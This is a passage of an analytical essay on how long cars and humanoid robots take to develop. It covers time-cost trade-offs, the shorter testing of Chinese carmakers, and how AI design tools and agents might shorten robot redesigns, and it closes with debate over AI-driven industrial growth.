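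Foreign companies can match these times when they work with Chinese engineers. Carscoops' *Chinese Brands Got So Fast At Developing New Cars* (2026) reports that Renault developed its new Twingo in China in 21 months. Volkswagen took 24 months for a car it developed with XPeng, which also makes the humanoid robot Iron.

The recent figures are less reliable than the older ones because these reports don't give clear start and end points, which can change the result a great deal. In 2004, American makers took 16 months to develop a car on an existing underbody, counting from the approved clay model, and 36 months to develop an all-new car, counting from the concept. A car reported to take 18 months could be closer to either kind.

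Counts of new models are even less useful because, as with robots, they depend on what counts as new. *中 신차 개발 5년서 2년으로 단축...안전·품질 검증 우려 커져* (설, 2026) reports 165 launches in China in the first half of 2026. *中国新车开发周期缩短，安全性能否得到保障？* (郑谊, 2026) gives more than 650 for the same six months, while Caixin's *Chinese Automakers’ Need for Speed Comes With a Price* (2026) gives a forecast of 173 for the whole year.

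Faster carmakers reuse proven components, run more stages in parallel and replace some physical tests with simulation. Gasgoo reports that Meng Chao of the state-owned carmaker SAIC told a forum that separating software from hardware helps cut development time to 18 to 20 months for a whole car and six to eight months for its software. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* estimates that a smaller range of models and components saves one to three months. Carmakers also update cars already in production. According to S&P Global, some non-structural improvements that would once have waited for a facelift or a new generation now arrive within weeks or months.

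### What the fastest makers gave up

Chinese electric-car makers saved some of the time by testing less. TechSpot cites research by the consultancy AlixPartners that found they drive about 600,000 km in durability tests on average, compared with about 3 million km for foreign brands. Stephen Dyer, a partner at AlixPartners, said Chinese makers may go ahead before they have finished every check. China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026) reports that one maker physically carried out only 2,000 of 10,000 door-handle tests and simulated the rest.

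It is less clear how much this has harmed the cars. *四部门收紧汽车新技术监管* (刘晓林, 2026) links nine makers' recalls of 4.276 million vehicles in 2026 to the risks of hidden door handles. More testing might have exposed those risks, but the fashion for hidden handles also contributed. A J.D. Power survey cited by 郑谊 found 231 problems per 100 new electric and hybrid cars in 2026, only five more than the year before. The survey covered new cars, so it can't show whether they will wear out early.

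On 10 October 2026, four Chinese government departments published draft rules that would require longer tests for new car models. Reliability driving would have to cover 30,000 km, twice the current minimum for electric cars. Environmental tests would have to last at least a year and include two winters and a summer. From 1 January 2027, the government would approve new models only if they had completed these tests.

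The year of testing limits development time more than the distance does. A car driven 600 km a day covers 30,000 km in 50 days, but winter road tests have to wait for winter. The draft accepts climate chambers and off-season tests if they work as well as road tests, but it is unclear whether they could shorten the year of testing. If they can't, a car developed in 18 months would need a testable prototype by month six, and no car could be developed in 12 months.

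Even without such a rule, Nissan's finance chief, Jérémie Papin, sees a limit to how much development time can be cut. TechSpot quotes him as saying that going from digital models to physical production takes about 12 months of "incompressible time". Figure similarly took about 13 months to go from announcing the design of Figure 03 to building one robot an hour. But Papin was speaking only for Nissan, and some of its rivals are trying to develop a whole car in 12 months.

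### The price of finishing sooner

A company can often finish a project sooner by paying more. Economists call this the time-cost trade-off, and Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) estimated it for 29 product innovations. In a 1989 review, Samuel Graves put the extra cost at roughly 1% to 2% for each 1% of time saved. At those rates, cutting a project from 24 months to 18 would raise its cost by 33% to 78%. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece, 2008) found the same kind of trade-off in 20 projects to set up factories abroad, so it applies to preparing for production as well as to design.

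Cutting the first few months from a redesign costs little, because the company can start some tasks earlier or pay suppliers for priority. To save more time, it may have to build several versions of a part at once, before it knows which one works, and throw most of them away. Starting each stage before the previous one has finished also means more guesses and more work to redo. As the schedule nears the shortest possible, spending more can barely shorten the remaining steps.

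One formula with this shape is

C = V × e^(φ / (t/α − 1)),

where C is the cost, t the time allowed, V the cost with no hurry at all, α the shortest possible time and φ a measure of how quickly the cost rises. The table uses invented values: V is $100 million, α is 12 months and φ is 0.2.

| Time allowed | Cost | Extra cost per month saved since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | $111 million | – |
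| 24 months | $122 million | $1 million |
| 18 months | $149 million | $4.5 million |
| 15 months | $223 million | $24 million |
| 13 months | $1,102 million | $440 million |

Few companies would pay to cut the last two months, so even a rich one in a hurry would probably take well over the 12-month minimum. An outsider who saw only its 15-month projects couldn't tell what the minimum was.

In practice, slower projects often cost more. Engineering hours and development time rose together across the 29 car projects, with a correlation of 0.69. F. M. Scherer, an economist who commented on the study by Clark and colleagues, had found that delays and cost overruns also went together in 11 weapons programmes. This means that a badly organised company can become faster and cheaper at the same time. It doesn't disprove the trade-off, which describes what a company would pay to speed up the same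 project.

Scherer also thought engineers would always find work to do, whether or not it was needed, unless their employer had more projects than it could handle. That may partly explain why Unitree launches so many robots with a small research staff.

### Why phones come out every year

Apple has released at least one new iPhone every year since 2007, but each takes more than a year to develop. Johny Srouji, who ran its chip design, told Mashable in 2017 that the company plans its chips three years ahead. To release a new chip every year, Apple must have teams working on about three at once, so the time between releases is shorter than the time each chip takes to develop.

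Many phones released yearly also keep much of the previous design. The iPhone 6, 6s, 7 and 8 came out in successive years with outer dimensions within half a millimetre of one another, though a lot changed inside. By the standard used here for robots, some of them might count only as revisions.

A robot maker could adopt the same schedule by paying for several teams. Apple spreads that cost over more than 200 million phones a year, but Unitree, one of the largest sellers of humanoids, sold 5,215 in 2025.

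### How far the comparison applies to robots

Robot makers have less time left to save than car makers had in 1985. By the estimate given earlier, Figure 03 took about 21 months from the start of design to volume production, half the Japanese average for cars in the 1980s. Robot makers also replace their products sooner, typically after about two years, while established car makers have redesigned most models about every five years. The example of cars shows that an industry's usual pace can be much slower than it could be, but it doesn't follow that robot makers could also cut their times by more than half.

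Selling few robots makes designs quicker to change, as with Unitree's hand-assembled robots, but it also reduces the financial reward for speed. Clark and colleagues calculated that delaying a very successful car could cost nearly $1 million in profit per day. Agility's revenue for all of 2025 was $1.8 million, so a robot maker usually has to justify the cost of hurrying by the sales it hopes to make later.

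Lighter regulation should make robots quicker to develop. No maker covered here reported having to test a robot through two winters before selling it, and most humanoids work indoors. This advantage may shrink as more robots work beside people without a fence, which Digit 5 is designed to do.

Unsettled designs tend to make redesigns take longer. Clark and colleagues described car projects as involving little doubt about whether the technology would work, but Tesla had no such assurance with the Optimus hand it abandoned. Overlapping the work is also riskier when a part may turn out to be the wrong idea, because the tools for it would be wasted. Yet rapid design changes may shorten the gap between releases even while lengthening each redesign, because they give makers a reason to replace a robot early.

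The methods that sped up car development may also help less with new kinds of parts. In the discussion of the car study, Mansfield noted that in other industries Japanese firms had a bigger advantage in modest improvements than in major innovations developed in-house.

The shortage of ready-made parts makes robots slower to develop too, and the car study gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Clark and colleagues measured the scope of a project as

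scope = share of parts that are new × share of parts engineered in-house.

Raising this number by 0.2 added six to eight months to a car project, depending on whether the estimate also allowed for Japan's general advantage. The average Japanese project scored about 0.4. A robot with 90% new parts, 90% of them engineered in-house, would score 0.81. If the same relationship held for robots, which nobody seems to have tested, the higher score would add 12 to 16 months.

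The exact number of months probably doesn't apply to robots, since Figure developed a robot of roughly this kind in about 15 months in total. But the formula shows two ways to save time without making engineers work faster. One is to reuse parts, as Unitree already does when it puts existing joints into a new robot. If half of a robot's parts were new and its maker engineered 90% of those, the score would fall to 0.45, close to that of the Japanese cars. The other is to buy more parts from suppliers that design them, which will become easier if suppliers start selling joints and hands good enough for humanoids.

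## How far could AI shorten the gap?

AI could bring better robots sooner by shortening each redesign, or by teaching existing robots to do more so that their owners have less need of new ones. AI already designs working circuit boards and small machines, but no maker seems to have measured how much time it saves on a whole humanoid. On the schedule assumed below, a redesign would be shortened by less than half even if the design work took no time.

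### Choosing a body in simulation

A simulator lets engineers reject a bad layout before they order parts for it. The start-up Humanoid used one to compare six leg layouts for its two-legged prototype. Oitzman reports that the engineers chose the actuators based on the torque each layout needed, where its mass sat and how stable its joints were. They also used simulated images to position the cameras and avoid blind spots.

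In a press release, Humanoid (2025, evidently a mistake for 2026) says this approach let it design its first prototypes in seven months. But the release also promotes the chipmaker NVIDIA's simulation software, and it doesn't estimate how long the same team would have needed without it.

The saving on control software is easier to measure. The company Humanoid trained its two-legged robot to walk using 52.5 million seconds of simulated practice, which took two days. A single physical robot would have needed about 20 months of nonstop walking to get the same amount of practice, so the simulation was roughly 300 times faster. Humanoid also says it can now train a new control program from scratch and run it on a real robot within 24 hours.

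Some researchers let the computer choose the body as well. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (Boekel, Ding and Della Santina, 2026) describes Dogger, a four-legged robot with 3D-printed legs. The thigh, shank and foot can each be up to 30% shorter or longer than normal. The stiffness of the knee spring and the angle at which it starts to push can also vary. One control program learned to walk with legs from across this range, in up to 8,192 simulated robots at once. The training took between 15 minutes and two hours on a desktop graphics card. A search procedure then used the program to test designs and picked the one that needed the least energy per metre.

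The team built the chosen legs, and with them the robot used 18.6% less energy per metre on an inspection task and 35.7% less when carrying a load. The baseline was a robot with normal legs and disengaged springs, so part of the saving may come just from using a spring. Still, in the team's comparisons, changing the leg lengths and springs together worked better than changing fewer things.

The search could change only a small part of the robot. The trunk, motors, sensors and computer stayed the same, and engineers had already worked out which leg sizes would fit. Smaller legs would have made a thigh linkage hit the motor's output axis, and larger ones would have made the front and back legs collide. Most of the slow work in developing a new generation falls outside the scope of such a limited search.

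AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had more freedom in *RoboBuilder* (2026). Four coding agents had to design robots that could cross obstacles. They chose standard parts and motors, designed a custom part for 3D printing and wrote the control program. The agents tried 12,774 different robots in simulation. People built 135 of the designs that passed, which took an estimated 240 hours, or less than two hours each. Only 66% of the passes in simulation were repeated on the real course.

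The agents solved nearly all the easy obstacles, some of them with mechanisms that conventional search methods hadn't found. They struggled with harder obstacles, and when one robot had to cross every obstacle. The robots were simple machines, such as spoked wheels and lever arms. A one-in-three failure rate is tolerable when a replacement takes two hours to build, but each failure might set a humanoid maker back by months.

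Agents have also designed walking robots that people then built. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) built a robot called Gorilla from an agent's design and ran learned movements on it. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) describes a computer-generated quadruped with three motorised joints in each leg. Users of the system had to specify the motors' size, torque and speed limits, and people designed the screw holes and fastenings by hand.

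### Circuit boards and casings

AI has improved quickly at electronics. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that the models the company tested a little over a year earlier couldn't reliably lay out a circuit board. Its newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and all three worked without any fixes to their circuits.

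EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the circuit diagrams, board layouts, built-in software and parts list from a short request. When copper tracks became crowded on the board for one of the devices, a speakerphone, the model moved signals to other pins on the chip. It scored 69% on an internal test of placing and connecting components, up from 25% for Claude Fable 5. The three prototypes don't show whether such devices would last or pass certification.

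OpenAI has published times for a similar project. Its *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* presents the company's models as an aid to mechanical design, circuit design and simulation. As a test, two members of its hardware team had GPT-6 Astra design a device for talking to the company's coding agent. They finished the design in less than a week, as a side project, and a contract manufacturer then made a small batch in less than a month, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026). If the design took nearly a week and manufacturing took nearly a month, manufacturing took about four times as long.

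The design would still need several rounds of review and changes before mass production. Astra hadn't always allowed for tolerances (the permitted variation in a part's size), assembly details or what the manufacturer could make.

Other companies report fast work on single boards. Diode, which built the devices from Anthropic's test, used a model to produce about 250 reference circuits in two weeks, and people reviewed the results. VentureBeat describes an 843-part computer laid out by AI from the start-up Quilter. A specialist normally does this stage by hand, placing the components and drawing the copper connections.

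Posch (2026) is more cautious in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, give or take 10 points, on a benchmark of electrical engineering tasks. But Posch notes that a production board has to handle unusual conditions, and that independent engineers should validate it before the maker commits to a production run. The developers who run the benchmark also make a circuit-design tool for AI agents, so they have an interest in the field's success.

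These savings might not bring a humanoid's release forward. In the earlier example of a critical path, the robot would have been released no sooner even if AI had finished the electronics and the control software instantly.

### How much faster design would save

Amdahl's law gives the total gain when only part of a job gets faster. Computer engineers use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, then

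total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A hypothetical redesign takes 14 months, with six for design and eight for making parts, assembly, tests and corrections, and none of these steps overlap. The total is the same as the gap between Figure's second and third robots, but the split is an assumption.

| Speed of design | Design | Everything else | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months | – |
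| Twice as fast | 3 months | 8 months | 11 months | 1.3 times |
| Ten times as fast | 0.6 months | 8 months | 8.6 months | 1.6 times |
| Instant | 0 | 8 months | 8 months | 1.75 times |

Once design is ten times faster, making it instant saves only about 18 more days. The rough estimate for Figure 03 gives a similar result. Design took about eight of the 21 months from the start of the project to a production rate of one robot an hour, so eliminating it would leave about 13 months, making the whole process 1.6 times faster.

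Parts, assembly and first tests can take much less than the eight months that remain in the example. Humanoid's two-legged prototype took five months in all, and Menlo had its legs walking in under 100 days, for less than $30,000 in research and development, though neither was a robot for sale.

### What if building became faster too?

To see what else AI could change, suppose the eight months consist of repeated rounds of building and testing. Each round takes four months: two to get parts, one to assemble the robot and get it working, and one to test it. If each round has a 50% chance of producing a good robot, the maker needs 1/0.5 = 2 rounds on average, or eight months. All these numbers are invented too, except a 66% pass rate taken from the small *RoboBuilder* machines. Design takes 0.6 months in every row.

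| Change, on top of design ten times faster | Average total | Gain over 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 months | 1.6 times |
| 66% of builds pass, instead of 50% | 6.7 months | 2.1 times |
| Three different designs built at once | 5.2 months | 2.7 times |
| Parts arrive in half a month, not two | 5.6 months | 2.5 times |
| All of these together | 3.2 months | 4.4 times |

Better simulators would raise the pass rate. In *RoboBuilder*, videos of real failures guide an update to the simulator, and the agents then redesign the robot. A failed build can therefore make later simulations more accurate, but someone has to build and test the robot first.

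Building three designs at once raises the chance that at least one works from 50% to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The maker then builds an average of 3.4 robots to get a working design, instead of two. These figures hold only if the designs fail independently. If engineers check all three in a simulator that overestimates how well the feet grip the floor, all three may slip, in which case the extra robots would save little time. The designs need to differ in the features the engineers are least sure about.

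Automated factories could shorten the wait for parts. CircuitHub, an American company, runs a circuit-board factory that can make 100 designs at once and that it describes as one large robot. *This American factory claims to beat Chinese PCB suppliers on speed* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that CircuitHub claims to deliver custom boards five days sooner than suppliers in Shenzhen, though at a higher price. In the example, saving five days in each of two rounds would shorten the 14-month redesign by about 2%, but only if the boards were the last parts to arrive.

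Getting the other parts quickly may be harder. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, a newsletter article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Keil (2026) expects AI to surpass human hardware engineers soon but argues that much of the work comes after the design. To cut a metal bracket, a machinist has to turn the drawing into instructions for the cutting machine and choose the block of metal, the clamps and the tools. Because these choices vary, the finished parts do too.

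Small errors can then add up in the assembled machine. If ten parts sit end to end and each is 0.1 mm too long, the stack is 1 mm too long, even if 0.1 mm is within the limit for each part. Random errors would partly cancel out, but parts made on the same machine may all be wrong in the same direction. Keil also points to complex assemblies from outside suppliers, which a robot maker can't hurry by improving its own design.

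AI can help with some of this work by planning the cuts, checking how errors combine or finding another supplier. It can also speed up repairs. Figure says its automatic alerts and diagnostics let it find the root cause of a robot's failure in minutes, but replacing a faulty part still has to wait until the new one arrives.

With every change in the table combined, assembly and testing make up almost two-thirds of the 3.2 months. A robot for mass production would take longer, because it also needs endurance tests, moulds and a production line.

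### Starting the next robot sooner

AI might shorten the gaps between releases more by relieving a shortage of engineers than by speeding up each design. According to the project accounts described earlier, at least 16 of the 26 months between Unitree's H1 and H2 passed before the company put serious work into H2. Even instant design would not have removed those months. But if Unitree waited because its engineers were busy with the smaller G1, AI agents doing some of the engineering might have let it start H2 earlier.

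The same could apply to Spot, whose designers moved on to other robots. It wouldn't apply to most of the eight years before the electric Atlas if nobody urgently needed a new Atlas then, which seems likely.

Companies are already using AI for this kind of work. 凤凰网 reports that the OpenAI hardware team's use of the company's models, measured by the amount of data the models process, has grown 23-fold since February 2026. The work includes mechanical drawings, simulations and design reviews for robots and computing equipment. The number of finished designs may not have grown as much, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing heavy use because it sells the models.

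### New skills for an old body

The hydraulic Atlas went eight years without a successor, but its engineers kept giving it new abilities. According to Boston Dynamics, it learned to run, flip, dance and carry heavy objects, sometimes doing several at once. The company says it used what it learned about balance and whole-body movement in its later designs. In its history, the company doesn't date each skill or say whether any of them needed new parts, so it's unclear from that account how quickly software alone improved the robot.

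Figure 03's stair climbing is a clearer case. Its walking software originally relied only on data about the robot's joints and motion, so on stairs and ramps an operator had to intervene and the robot needed special hand-tuned modes. In spring 2026 Figure connected the software to the head cameras. A vision program turns the two camera views into a 3D picture of what lies ahead, which the walking software uses to place the feet. Figure trained the software in simulation on thousands of randomly varied terrains, and the robot then climbed real stairs without further tuning.

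No part of the body changed, but the new software relied on cameras and computers that the designers had already installed. A maker can allow for later improvements by fitting better sensors and more computing power than the first software needs, though this adds cost, weight and heat.

General-purpose AI models can also help old robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who gave GPT-6 Astra control of a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five rounds, the arm had painted a convincing Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture. In November, OpenAI moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general-purpose models began to run robots, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). A robot arm doesn't have to keep its balance, so the painting is only weak evidence about humanoids, but it suggests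 that a robot could improve whenever someone releases a better general-purpose model.

### When the body is the limit

In his February 2026 interview, Brett Adcock argued that Figure's robots needed more data rather than better hardware. The company had just shown its Helix 2 software, which, according to TBPN Digest, could control more than 30 joints about 200 times a second using two processors inside the robot. Helix 2 could unload and reload a dishwasher, and Adcock said the same system could do laundry if it had enough examples. Those examples must match what the robot senses and how it can move, so generic recordings of people aren't enough.

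If Adcock is right, a new body could slow progress for a while. Data from an old robot hand may be less useful for a new one with different joints or sensors, and the maker would have to collect some of it again. Dogger offers a possible way around this, because one control program worked with many leg designs. But those designs differed in only five dimensions and all had the same motors.

In the same interview, Adcock said that hardware did limit Chinese humanoids, because Unitree's robots had too little onboard computing to run Helix and Chinese robots lacked five-fingered hands. He was describing competitors' robots, so his account shouldn't be taken as neutral. Still, his claims about hardware and data are compatible, because data can become the main limit only once a robot has a good enough computer and hands.

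Software can't make a motor produce more torque than it can withstand. Agility redesigned Digit's body as well as its software so that the robot could work safely beside people.

Better software could either lengthen or shorten the gaps between generations. A maker has less reason to replace a robot that keeps gaining skills, as may have happened with the hydraulic Atlas. But once the AI can plan delicate work with individual fingers, a weak or clumsy hand limits the robot more than before.

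### Could AI speed up the whole physical economy?

Some researchers expect AI to transform industry, including the factories that make robots. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, considers in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* what would happen if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. He believes that current systems are not close to this, but argues that once they were, they could also operate robots, and the economy would no longer depend on a limited number of workers.

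His estimate uses US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings each one owns. He replaces the workers with robots and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together by reinvesting what they make. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

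Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so the economy in his model grows by making more copies of existing machines. He does not forecast how quickly anyone could redesign a robot. A larger industrial base could indirectly speed up redesigns, because it would have more cutting machines and toolmakers. At first, though, redesigns might take longer. Binder expects investors to compete for scarce machinery and push up prices in the early years, and a small robot maker might have to wait behind them for parts.

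He also states that "Hardware is not the bottleneck" for robotic automation. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. This is good evidence that simple machines can do a lot under intelligent control. It is weaker evidence about humanoids, which have to carry their own batteries and fit many small moving parts into a hand. Binder answers that robots needn't look human, and that factories can attach tools directly to a robot's arm. If he is right, the slow progress of humanoid hands would matter less to industry than to Figure and Tesla.

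One objection to predictions of explosive economic growth is that AI may never automate some tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument applies to an economy's total output, but not to how long a single project takes. Twenty times as many technicians could run 20 times as many endurance tests, but each test would take just as long.

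*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, discusses the case for even faster growth, with an economy that doubles every week, and how natural resources might limit it. It describes three phases: AI directing human workers, then machines that build copies of themselves, and finally manufacturing that places individual atoms precisely. If factories ever worked that way, today's delays for moulds and machining would be a poor guide to how long a redesign takes. But nobody can build a robot that way now, so the idea gives no estimate of how long the next few generations will take.

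In another Forethought interview, Binder explains why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. If the same were true of robots, a maker that expected to replace each one after a year could skip the tests meant to prove that its joints last ten. Customers might accept this because, according to Binder's article, a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Today's humanoids can't do that, and even a disposable robot has to be safe around people for as long as it is in use.

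The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, expects much slower change. His August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates processes that he thinks people often confuse. He says new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, though hype can spread much faster. Software typically needs 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, and hardware needs even longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use.

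His main hardware example is the self-driving car. He heard a talk about one running on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a Google prototype in 2012. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

A reader replied that these cycles seem to be getting shorter and suggested that 10 years might now be enough. Brooks dismissed this as the "this time is different" mistake, which he said everyone in his examples had made. His examples show that early enthusiasm is a poor guide to the speed of adoption, but he picked them to make that point, and they don't test whether adoption has sped up on average. Binder cites evidence that it has, namely that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived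 skilled labour than like cars or trains. Brooks could fairly respond that opening a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around robots.

Brooks's long time scales are compatible with rapid redesigns. He notes that once a technology works reliably in the laboratory, major new variations can appear about every six months. Humanoid makers could therefore show a new generation every year and still need decades to put robots into most of the workplaces that could use them.
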